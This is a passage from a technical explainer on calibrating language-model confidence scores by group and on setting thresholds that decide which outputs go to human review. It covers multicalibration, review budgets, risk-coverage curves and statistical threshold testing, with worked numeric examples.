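| French at 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 240 |
| handwritten at 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 240 |
| French at 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 180 |

The first patch is right for French documents on average but wrong for both halves of them, and it sends 100 reliable outputs to review. Later patches correct this, and the algorithm eventually separates the combination from the rest, although nobody had listed it as a group.

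### What a threshold needs from each group

An operator with one threshold needs a much weaker condition than multicalibration. The saving from accepting a set of outputs depends only on the set's size and average accuracy, so two inequalities were enough to protect the whole population. They also protect a group if its average confidence matches its accuracy among accepted outputs and, separately, among escalated outputs. This requires two averages to match per group, instead of one at every confidence level.

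Detommaso and colleagues arrived at conditions of this kind for a different reason: they wanted to patch larger sets, because averages over larger sets are more reliable. Their improved algorithm uses all the outputs in a group with a confidence of at least p, or all those with at most p, instead of only those with exactly p. They prove that perfect multicalibration means the same thing whether it is defined by exact confidences or by these thresholds, as long as accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

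Checking calibration only at the operator's threshold still misses some savings. Suppose a group has 100 outputs with confidence 0.96, of which 85% are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.99, of which 97% are correct. Accepting all 200 costs 360 units. Average confidence is 0.975 and accuracy is 0.91, so a patch on everything above the threshold lowers both scores by 0.065, to 0.895 and 0.925. All 200 outputs then go to review, at a cost of 200 units. A second check, at a cutoff between the two scores, would show that the higher-scoring 100 are 97% correct. Raising their score to 0.97 would let them skip review and reduce the total cost to 160 units.

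Requiring the averages to match at every cutoff in every group gives step calibration by group. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, study this condition for one predictor that serves many users, such as an intensive-care doctor and an actuary, who care about different patients and different errors. Its core is that, for every group g and every confidence v,

|average over g of (Y − s) × [s ≤ v]| ≤ ε / √(share of g),

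where the bracket is 1 for outputs with a confidence of at most v and 0 for the rest. The tolerance is looser for smaller groups, about 3.2ε for a group that makes up a tenth of all outputs. The difference between two cutoffs is an interval, so this is cutoff calibration within each group, up to a factor of 2.

Their full definition adds conditions based on rival predictors, such as a second vendor's confidence score. They prove that if a score also meets these conditions, anyone can treat it as the true probability and do nearly as well as the best rival, in every listed group and for a very broad class of losses. Step calibration is therefore enough for good decisions under many losses at once. Multicalibration also provides these, and they are often given as its main benefit.

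| Requirement within each group | Averages to check per group | What it guarantees the group |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | one | nothing about the accepted outputs |
| No bias above or below the threshold | two | costs no higher than reviewing everything or accepting everything |
| Step calibration | one per cutoff | the best result that any threshold on the score could give, at any costs |
| Multicalibration | one per confidence level | the best result that any use of the score could give, at any costs |

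The last two rows are equivalent when the conditions hold exactly, but they differ when scores are only nearly calibrated. In that case, full multicalibration also protects against a dip within a group, where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. It is also the right requirement if people read the number itself. Someone who sees "96%" beside an answer about tax law will take it to describe answers like that one, and an average over everything above 0.95 doesn't support that reading.

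In *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings*, Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2026) go further in fitting the groups to the decision, using the sets that candidate decision rules would select. Their main case is choosing the best pairing from predicted values, but they note that the method extends to learning with rejection. Suppose a reviewer suggests accepting everything except handwritten French documents. The operator adds two groups to the list, the outputs that this rule accepts and the outputs that the threshold accepts under the corrected score. If the corrected score has no bias on either group, it gives the true saving from both policies. The threshold's estimated saving is at least as large as the rule's, because the threshold accepts every output with a positive estimated saving. The ordinary threshold therefore does at least as well as the suggested rule, up to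 the tolerance, and the operator doesn't have to build exceptions into the software. Anyone who only wants the best of a few rules can test each on labelled cases, which Colini Baldeschi and colleagues acknowledge takes fewer samples.

### Choosing groups for language models

In lending or medicine, the groups usually come from columns in a table, such as age or region. A prompt to a language model has no such columns, so Detommaso and colleagues form groups in two ways. The first is to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and treat each cluster of prompts as a group. The second is to ask the language model yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics, whether it is ambiguous, or whether it needs at least high-school knowledge. Each question defines a group, and the groups can overlap.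 These groups are easier for people to understand than clusters, but every question takes extra computation and time for each new prompt, and the model may answer it wrongly. Either way, the system must be able to determine a case's groups when it arrives. A group can also depend on the person who would review the case, for example on how confident that person is.

The extra computation matters in practice. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) similarly distinguishes calibration methods for code revision by whether they need more model runs. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression need only the original run, while asking the model whether its answer is true, or sampling more answers, needs further runs. Clustering an embedding takes little computation compared with either of these. An operator who handles code could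 also get groups from the programming language or the repository without extra computation.

Detommaso and colleagues tested their methods on six question-answering datasets with four models that are now several generations old, among them Mistral-7B. The starting confidence was the probability that the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the average squared error was as follows:

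| Method | Uses groups? | Squared error on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 0.305 |
| Histogram binning | no | 0.230 |
| Logit intercept and slope | no | 0.228 |
| Basic patching algorithm | yes | 0.252 |
| Improved patching algorithm | yes | 0.225 |
| Logistic regression for multiaccuracy | yes | 0.224 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration, and accounting for groups added little. The basic patching algorithm did worse on all six datasets than histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. A single regression with one adjustment for each group did about as well as the improved algorithm, though it guarantees only multiaccuracy.

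However, groups can help more in particular subjects than the squared error over all questions suggests. On medical questions, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.055 after histogram binning and 0.006 after improved patching, which correspond to typical gaps of about 23 and 8 percentage points. Improved patching had the smallest gap in 10 of 16 subjects, but in medicine the plain intercept and slope did almost as well without any groups, at 0.007.

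Fedorova and colleagues found clearer gains in October 2026, with groups based on how the model reasoned. A second language model judges whether Qwen3-8B's written reasoning expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or independently checks a step. On four benchmarks, adding these groups to topic groups lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0%. On MMLU, the error was 0.137 with histogram binning, 0.127 with topic groups and 0.112 with both kinds of group. Groups based on reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, so much of the error seems to follow a pattern that subjects share. In one example, in all six subjects they show, answers with a high starting confidence were less accurate than histogram binning predicted when the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and more accurate when it didn't.

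They also prove that a new group can lower the squared error only if it carries information about the score's errors that the existing groups lack. Even then, an improvement isn't certain. The written reasoning only has to be statistically related to the errors, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The method works with any starting score, including one from a model acting as a judge, and it also lowered the squared error on the task of detecting unsafe responses.

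### Learning the groups from data

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives the need to write a list of groups as one reason why companies had made little use of multicalibration. Its method, in use at Meta, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It fits a series of small decision trees that predict the remaining error from these features and the current confidence. A branch might read "country is France and confidence is above 0.9", which combines a group with a range of scores. Correcting the scores changes which outputs fall in that range, so the method fits new trees to the corrected scores and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls. On four large datasets, this took 20 to 35 rounds.

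Tax and colleagues check calibration over intervals of the score within each group, so their target is cutoff calibration by group, which is close to what a threshold policy needs. On 11 public datasets, with a very large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced the calibration error in the worst group by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original patching algorithm. MCGrad's lead was much smaller on short lists of groups chosen in advance. It reduced the error by 54%, compared with 51% for a rival tree method that was given the list and 36% for the original algorithm.

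In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. In an evaluation of 120 other models, expected calibration error fell for 86% of them and rose by at least 7.6% for about a tenth. Tax and colleagues attribute those increases mostly to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. This is good evidence that the method works at scale. But the models were binary classifiers and the results measure prediction quality, so they don't show how much a review policy for language-model outputs would save.

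### Overfitting

The patching algorithm relies on measured accuracies, which are unreliable for the many combinations of group and confidence level that contain few cases. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.90 in each of 50 such combinations, and the operator has 20 labelled outputs from each. By chance, about 39% of the combinations will show at most one error in 20. The algorithm will set their scores to 0.95 or 1.00, so their outputs will be accepted when they should all go to review. Repeated patching makes the problem worse, because each patch depends on the results of earlier ones, and the algorithm keeps searching the same data for the largest deviation.

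Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deal with this by adding noise to the algorithm's queries, a data-privacy technique that keeps it from fitting its sample too closely. Detommaso and colleagues use simpler measures. Besides patching larger sets, they correct each set with an intercept and slope, skip very small sets, and stop when the squared error on held-out data no longer falls. These changes account for the gap between the basic and improved algorithms in the table above. As a similar safeguard, MCGrad requires more cases for a correction where confidence is already close to 0 or 1. This helps an operator with a threshold of 0.95, whose accepted outputs all have confidence close to 1.

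### When ordinary recalibration is enough

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. On tabular data about people, simple neural networks were already about as well calibrated in their worst group as the algorithms could make them. Poorly calibrated models improved, but isotonic regression often improved them nearly as much. Good results also required a long search over settings. Labelled cases reserved for post-processing also can't be used to train the model. On a set of mortgage applications, the split between training and post-processing data that gave the best worst-group calibration lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

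The algorithms helped more with images and text. For a model that rates product reviews, they reduced the worst group's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.078. However, they also lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%. For a model that detects toxic comments, they reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032 without using the groups.

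These findings are a good reason to try isotonic regression before anything more elaborate. They apply less well to language models' confidence scores, because Hansen and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each model for the task on which they tested it, while an operator usually applies a general language model to documents it was never fitted to. In the experiments by Fedorova and colleagues, using groups worked better than histogram binning on all four benchmarks. Operators can check their own data by recalibrating without groups and then measuring the error rate among the accepted outputs of each important group. If no group's rate is far above 5%, patching would help little.

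### How many labelled outputs groups require

To estimate a group's 5% error rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an operator needs to label about 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456 of the group's accepted outputs. If the group makes up a tenth of all accepted outputs, a random sample of them would have to contain about 4,560 to include that many, so sampling directly from the group takes far fewer labels. An output that belongs to several groups counts towards each. An operator can detect a gross failure like group B's with far fewer labels, but a group with an error rate of 6% or 7% is hard to tell from one at 5%.

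The number of labelled outputs needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups. With 20 groups, an average of one estimate will miss by more than 2 points. To be 95% sure that none does, the operator needs about 1,090 labelled outputs per group. For all 77,520 combinations of four attributes, the operator needs roughly 2,900 per group, though most of those groups would never contain that many outputs.

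In theory, the number of samples needed for multicalibration shows the same slow growth with the number of groups, but it rises steeply as the allowed error shrinks. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) cites recent work by Collina and colleagues and by Noarov and Roth that together shows that about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient for a total error of ε, apart from a term for the number of groups. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many samples. For step calibration by group, Balakrishnan and colleagues need only about 1/ε² samples if the score may be partly random, and 1/ε³ if it may not. Randomness is awkward in a review policy because the system could accept a form one day and escalate an identical one the next.

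The total error in these results is an average over all outputs, so a small group's own error can be much larger. If a group makes up a tenth of outputs, keeping its own error below 0.02 requires a total error of about 0.002. By the 1/ε³ rule, that takes a thousand times as many samples as a total error of 0.02. The rule describes the hardest possible data, so real data can need far fewer samples, but it is still a reason to check one threshold in a few groups before attempting every level in all of them.

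Okoroafor's own results concern collections of groups too large to check one by one, such as all small decision trees. Earlier efficient algorithms for such collections needed 1/ε⁷ samples or more, while his needs about d/ε³, where d measures how complex the collection is. He also shows that checking someone else's score can be harder than producing a good one. For some collections, no efficient algorithm can approximate the multicalibration error of a given predictor unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. So a customer who doubts a vendor's claim about "all subgroups" may have no practical way to test it, but can still test any short list of subgroups.

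### Groups that nobody listed

*Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, by Derhake, Devic and colleagues, points out that multicalibration does not guarantee calibration in a group outside the list. A score can even be calibrated in every listed group, with every output in at least one of them, and still be miscalibrated overall. Suppose French and handwritten documents overlap as before, in three equal parts, and every output has a confidence of 0.96. If 94% of the outputs with only one of the properties and 98% of those with both are correct, each group is 96% correct, but only 95.3% of all outputs are correct. Adding "all outputs" to the list would fix this case.

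No list of groups can be complete. Hansen and colleagues observe that almost any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated on some group, such as the cases it gets wrong, and that requiring calibration there amounts to requiring a perfect predictor. An operator therefore has to decide which groups matter. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that need protection for their own sake, such as medical questions, from groups that are listed only because they reveal errors. An operator can replace a group of the second kind whenever a better one turns up, but removing one of the first kind is a decision about whom the policy protects.

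Derhake and colleagues also examine how to measure the remaining error. One measure is the distance from multicalibration, which extends the distance from calibration to every listed group. They show that no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general, because a tiny change in one true probability can make it jump. Another measure is the distance from calibration in the worst group, adjusted for group size. It can be small even when the nearest score with half the error is far away, because correcting one group can make an overlapping group worse. One of their solutions is to require calibration on the intersections of groups as well. An operator with a few groups would then check "French and handwritten" separately, which is feasible only while the intersections contain enough labelled outputs.

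### Calibration and equal error rates

Some definitions of fairness require errors to fall equally on different groups. In one version, the average score of correct outputs must be the same in every group, and so must the average score of wrong outputs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a score can't generally meet this requirement and also be calibrated within groups.

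A short calculation shows why. Let μ be a group's overall accuracy, a the average score of its correct outputs and b that of its wrong ones. Calibration within the group makes the average score equal to μ, so

μ = μ × a + (1 − μ) × b.

If a and b are the same for two groups, both values of μ must solve this equation. It has only one solution unless a = 1 and b = 0, so either the two groups have the same accuracy or the score is perfect.

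The patch on group B shows the conflict at a threshold. Before the patch, the operator accepted every output, so both groups had the same rates, with no correct outputs reviewed and no errors caught. After it, all of B's outputs go to review, including 78 correct ones, while none of A's do, including 882 correct ones. Reviewers therefore catch all of B's errors and none of A's. If the operator knows only which group an output belongs to, equal rates would require reviewing the same share of both groups. The way to do that with the lowest loss is to accept everything, which loses 800 units, compared with 460 under the patch.

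Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with the example of Tay–Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic test that lowered their predicted risk to equalise error rates would serve them badly. The researchers accept that deliberate correction can be right elsewhere, for example where past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries. For a review policy, whether correction is right depends on how review affects people. If review only corrects mistakes, group B benefits from getting more of it. If it delays a payment by three weeks, the 78 people in B whose outputs were correct have a legitimate complaint, even though the score is calibrated for their group.

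That complaint is about discrimination in the statistical sense, since the patched score gives every document in B the same 0.78. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues criticise calibration for large groups for this reason, and recommend also calibrating for the identifiable subgroups within them. Suppose half of B's documents are typed, with one error in 50, and half are handwritten, with 21 errors in 50. Patching the two halves separately lets the operator accept the typed ones without review. The total cost falls from 460 units to 430, and the share of B's correct outputs that wait for review falls from 100% to 37%.

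## Thresholds set by a review budget or a target error rate

When a budget fixes the number of reviews, only the ranking of outputs by confidence determines which ones people review, so applying one correction function to every score usually doesn't change the selection. If reviewers check the 2,000 least confident of 10,000 outputs, they will see the same 2,000 after halving every score or applying any other strictly increasing function.

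The rescaling has to be strictly increasing because outputs with tied scores can no longer be ranked against each other. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a confidence of 0.60, another 1,000 have 0.80, and both confidence levels are accurate. A team that can check only 1,000 outputs takes those at 0.60 and catches 400 errors. If histogram binning gives all 2,000 a score of 0.70, the team has to pick at random and catches about 300. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this reason.

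Isotonic regression also creates ties, but only where accuracy fails to rise with confidence. For the weakly calibrated score from earlier, 2,000 reviews cover the 1,500 outputs at 0.70 and 500 at 0.90, and catch 572 errors. Isotonic regression merges the 0.90 and 0.96 levels, so the last 500 reviews fall on a random mixture of the two and the total rises to about 585. Full recalibration correctly ranks the 0.96 group below the 0.90 group, which raises the total to 594.

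If outputs arrive one at a time, the operator can't sort them all first and has to set the threshold from past scores. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of 1,000 past scores, the share sent to review will usually be between 17.5% and 22.5%. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require labeled outputs.

### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, against coverage, the share of outputs accepted, as the threshold is lowered. With score A, which separates an easier half of the outputs from a harder half, risk stays at 1% up to 50% coverage, then rises to 7.75% at 80% coverage and 10% at full coverage.

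The curve also gives the cost of any budget. At the costs used here, the average cost per output is

20 × coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage).

For score A, this is 0.6 units at 50% coverage and 1.44 at 80%. An organisation that can review only 2,000 of 10,000 outputs therefore loses 14,400 units, more than it would lose by reviewing them all. The budget policy makes the best use of those 2,000 reviews but doesn't show that 2,000 is too few.

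Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that selective risk is suitable for judging a single threshold but not for averaging over many. It proposes multiplying risk by coverage instead, which gives the share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong. This product also appears in the cost formula, so it is more useful to an operator who incurs a loss for each error.

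### The gap to a perfect ordering

A perfect ordering would accept every correct output before any wrong one. If 90% of outputs are correct, its risk is zero up to a coverage of 90%. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference in accuracy between this ideal and a real system, at the same coverage, the selective-classification gap. They prove that it is at most the sum of five parts:

| Part | Cause | What reduces it |
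|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | the input doesn't settle the answer | cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation error | the model is too limited for the task | a larger or better-trained model |
| Ranking error | confidence puts outputs in the wrong order | scores that use more information about each case |
| Statistical noise | the sample is small | more labelled outputs |
| Remaining slack | incomplete training, or data unlike the training data | better training, adapting to the new data |

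Scores A and B show how ranking error differs from the rest of the gap. At 80% coverage, score A has an accuracy of 92.25%, so its gap is 7.75 points. If 0.99 and 0.81 are the true probabilities, none of that gap is ranking error, because no ordering based on them would do better. Score B gives every output the same confidence, so its accepted outputs are a random selection with an accuracy of 90%. Its gap is therefore 10 points, and the 2.25 points by which it exceeds score A's gap are ranking error.

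Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap for two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. Increasing the model's size from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy on MMLU from 59.6% to 74.5% and cut the average gap over all coverage levels from 10.7 to 8.2 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gap fell from 11.4 to 9.1 points.

For the smaller model, the average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter. The researchers attribute this difference to Bayes noise. However, they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them. This probably mixes ambiguous questions with merely difficult ones, so a better model could still close part of that gap.

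### Why temperature scaling barely changes the order

Temperature scaling can't change how outputs rank by confidence when there are two possible answers, because the scaled confidence always rises with the original, but it occasionally can when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one output has probabilities of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and another has 0.512, 0.463 and 0.025. The first output has the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 3 the confidences become 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order.

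In this example, the reversal happens only above a temperature of about 1.7 and requires the two outputs to have very different runner-up answers. Most pairs keep their order, so the ranking error hardly changes.

The experiments support this. Rabanser and Papernot tested three sizes of image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling clearly lowered expected calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because their predictions tend to differ on difficult images, which moves those images down the order. The results for Gemma 3 followed the same pattern.

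To test whether a better order was possible, they trained a second, small network to predict from a classifier's internal features whether its answer was wrong. On CIFAR-100, this network ordered the answers clearly better than raw or temperature-scaled confidence did, but hardly better than the confidence of the five-network average. An operator with access to a model's internals can run the same test before adopting a new score.

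Information about groups can also improve the review order, so multicalibration can help under a budget even where pooled recalibration can't. In the example with groups A and B, all 1,000 outputs share one score, so a team that can review 100 picks at random and catches about four of the 40 errors. Once a correction has lowered group B's scores, the team reviews group B and catches 22.

### A larger model with a higher calibration error

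*Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) compares three models that choose among listed answers in Chinese. The table gives their results on about 305,000 test decisions. The last two columns convert these results to 10,000 decisions, of which 2,000 can be reviewed.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Accuracy at 80% coverage | Errors let through | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
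| 0.8 billion | 83.1% | 0.27% | 92.5% | 598 | 65% |
| 2 billion | 84.1% | 0.64% | 93.2% | 541 | 66% |
| 4 billion | 86.0% | 1.00% | 94.7% | 422 | 70% |

The largest model has the highest calibration error but is still the best of the three for deferral. This is partly because it makes fewer errors, but its confidence also ranks them better, since the same number of reviews catches a larger share of them. An operator who chose by calibration error would pick the smallest model and let 176 more errors through, at a cost of about 3,500 units.

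All three calibration errors are small, but the smallest model's is low partly because opposite errors cancelled when the subject areas were combined. After temperature scaling, its final version had an error of 0.28% over all decisions, but between 1.1% and 4.0% in each of the four subject areas. It was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on financial and medical ones.

Under a budget policy, such differences between subjects send too many financial decisions to review and too few general ones. Yan and Guo recommend a separate temperature for each subject where the subject is known. Unlike a single temperature, separate temperatures can change the order of outputs from different subjects. Yan and Guo don't report how much this would improve deferral.

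The best model overall may also not be the best on a particular subject. On legal questions, the 2-billion-parameter model had a slightly worse risk–coverage curve than the 0.8-billion-parameter one, with an area under the curve of 13.8% against 13.3%.

### When a higher threshold always helps

Raising the confidence threshold does not always make the accepted outputs more accurate, though operators usually assume it does. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* shows that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy exactly when each band of confidence is no more accurate, on average, than everything above it. The outputs accepted at a lower threshold are those accepted at a higher one plus the band between them, so their accuracy is a weighted average of the two. If the band is more accurate than the outputs above it, raising the threshold to exclude the band lowers accuracy.

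The weakly calibrated score fails this test, because its outputs at 0.96 are less accurate than those at 0.90.

A stricter condition is that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It implies the first condition, but the reverse doesn't hold, and the difference matters when review capacity is limited. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs at each of three confidence levels, with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 99% from lowest to highest. Raising the threshold increases accuracy from 83% to 84.5% to 99%. But a team that can review only 1,000 outputs checks the lowest level and catches 200 errors, when reviewing the middle level would have caught 300.

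Both conditions concern order, so an operator can check them on labelled outputs without first calibrating the score. The paper does this for 10,000 hospital stays that a model sorted into 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose across all five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest, so a higher threshold always improved accuracy. But a score can meet both conditions and still leave almost all the work to reviewers. A threshold of 0.8 gave 93.0% accuracy but covered only 3% of stays, and a threshold of 0.95 gave 98.6% accuracy but covered only 0.9%.

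A test on film ratings shows how ranking predictions by confidence can fail. The confidence score was based on how many past ratings the system had for a user and a film. For new users, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the system predicted later ratings from earlier ones, dropping the least confident tenth helped slightly, but dropping a quarter raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035. The number of past ratings didn't show which users' tastes had changed.

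### Testing a threshold against a target

An operator with a target error rate needs evidence about the outputs a threshold would accept. Suppose 10 of 500 randomly sampled outputs above the threshold are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 3.4%, a sample of 500 would contain about 17 errors on average, and 10 or fewer only 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3.4%, so the threshold meets a target error rate of 5%.

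A small sample can't show that the error rate meets the target, even if it contains no errors. The operator needs at least 59 accepted outputs without a mistake for a 5% target, and at least 299 for a 1% target.

Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because each test has a 5% chance of passing a threshold that is too low. With 20 independent tests of bad thresholds, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Tests on the same sample share data, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each of 20. With 10 errors in 500, the upper bound on the error rate then rises from 3.4% to about 4.5%.

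Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a less costly method called fixed-sequence testing. The operator starts with the highest threshold, moves down in a set order, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%. To end up with a bad threshold, the procedure has to pass the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. For example, with a 5% target and 1,000 labelled outputs:

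| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.97 | 350 | 5 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 650 | 22 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.85 | 750 | 33 | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The operator chooses a threshold of 0.90, but would have chosen 0.85 based on the observed error rate alone. The first threshold tested must not be too high. If it accepted only 20 outputs, the upper bound on the error rate would be 14% even with no errors, and the procedure would stop at once.

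The method works whether or not the score is calibrated, but a poor ranking makes it stop early, which lowers coverage. It also controls only the average error rate, so the operator accepts the 150 outputs scored between 0.90 and 0.95 even though 8% of them are wrong.

### Language-model judges that escalate

Jung and colleagues apply this method to language models that judge which of two texts is better. A judgement counts as correct if it agrees with the majority of human annotators. The cheapest model judges first, and if its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

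The models' own confidence was unreliable. When GPT-4-turbo compared summaries of online posts, the probability it gave its chosen answer had an expected calibration error of 19.6%. Jung and colleagues prompted the model five times, each time with five examples of one human annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. This lowered the calibration error to 3.9% and raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755.

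They then set a target of 90% agreement, to be met with a probability of at least 90%. They chose thresholds on 500 labelled comparisons, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.90 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
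| Three models in sequence, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second row gives the result of relying on calibration that the model lacks. The threshold in the third row was chosen from labelled data instead, but it still met the target less than half the time. The lowest threshold whose observed error is just under the target has about an even chance of being too low. With testing against the upper bound, the success rate nearly doubled and coverage fell by only 2 points. However, the last row also uses a sequence of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test. The two weaker models made more than half of the accepted judgements.

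These models are now several generations old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. It covers the average error rate of accepted cases, for new cases from the same population as the labelled ones. The stated probability refers to the labelled sample, so if many operators each drew their own sample and used a 95% bound, at most about 5% would get a threshold that misses the target. Jung and colleagues contrast this with methods that control only the average error over all possible samples, under which an operator can miss the target more often.

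The guarantee doesn't extend to each group. Together, the 1,000 outputs from groups A and B would meet a 5% error target even though group B has many errors.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested whether abstaining helps all groups equally, using five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the model must detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

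Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The group with the lowest initial accuracy did much worse:

- On photographs labelled by hair colour, its accuracy fell as coverage fell.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% when average coverage fell to half. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

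Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong outputs but picks them regardless of group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group than the hypothetical ones, so abstention favoured the groups already doing well.

The distribution of confidence within a group explains this. Jones and colleagues convert confidence to half its logit and give wrong outputs a negative sign. Suppose these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in a group where 90% of outputs are correct. Accepting only outputs with confidence of at least 0.88 raises accuracy to 98%. In a group with the same spread but only 40% correct, the same threshold lowers accuracy to 32%, because most of the confident outputs are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, a group's accuracy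 before abstention determines whether abstention raises or lowers it.

They therefore trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The training requires group labels, which developers don't always have.

Recalibration is limited in how much it can help the groups in these experiments, because the groups are defined partly by the correct answer. Suppose 1,000 X-rays show no chest tube, 30 of the patients have fluid, and the model answers "no fluid" every time with a confidence of 0.97. The score is perfectly calibrated for patients without a tube. At 20 units per missed case and 1 per review, accepting all the answers costs 600 units and reviewing them costs 1,000. But the model is wrong about every patient who has fluid and no tube, and an operator can't set a separate threshold for those patients because the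 model's task is to find them. Raising the cost of a missed case to 50 units protects them, because the threshold for accepting "no fluid" rises to 0.98 and all 1,000 X-rays go to a doctor.

### Shared and group thresholds

When the operator knows an output's group before deciding, separate thresholds are possible. Suppose 10,000 outputs come from two groups and have two levels of confidence:

| Group | Confidence | Outputs | Errors | Error rate |
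|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.98 | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Larger | 0.90 | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
| Smaller | 0.98 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Smaller | 0.90 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The overall error rate is 4.6%, so a shared threshold with a 5% target accepts everything:

| Policy | Accepted | Errors let through, larger group | Errors let through, smaller group | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold, 5% target overall | 10,000 | 180 | 280 | 9,200 |
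| Shared threshold of 0.95 | 7,000 | 60 | 80 | 5,800 |
| Group thresholds, 5% target in each group | 8,000 | 180 | 0 | 5,600 |
| Threshold of 0.95 after correcting scores by group | 6,000 | 60 | 0 | 5,200 |

Setting a separate target error rate for each group protects the smaller group, but the larger group's outputs scored 0.90 still skip review because that group's average error rate meets the target. Correcting the scores within each group before setting the thresholds gives the lowest cost.

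Group information also helps if the budget allows exactly 3,000 reviews. The original scores send all outputs at 0.90 to review, which catches 320 errors. Sending the outputs with the highest error rates catches about 340. Reviewing the least confident 30% of each group would catch only about 244. That would miss nearly 100 more errors than choosing by error rate, and most of those would fall on the smaller group.

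Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more labelled outputs. To have 95% confidence in ten group thresholds at once, an operator can allow each test a 0.5% chance of error. Each group then needs at least 104 accepted outputs without a mistake, compared with 59 for a single threshold.

Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use abstention to turn away people it would rather not serve. Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that a developer can manipulate a model's uncertainty in this way while keeping its accuracy high, and proposes calibration audits as part of the defence. If 95% of a group's outputs with a confidence of 0.60 are correct, the scores are too low and hold those people back without good reason. A check of overall accuracy would miss this, so calibration within groups is worth auditing even where a review budget sets the threshold.

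## When the human reviewer can also be wrong

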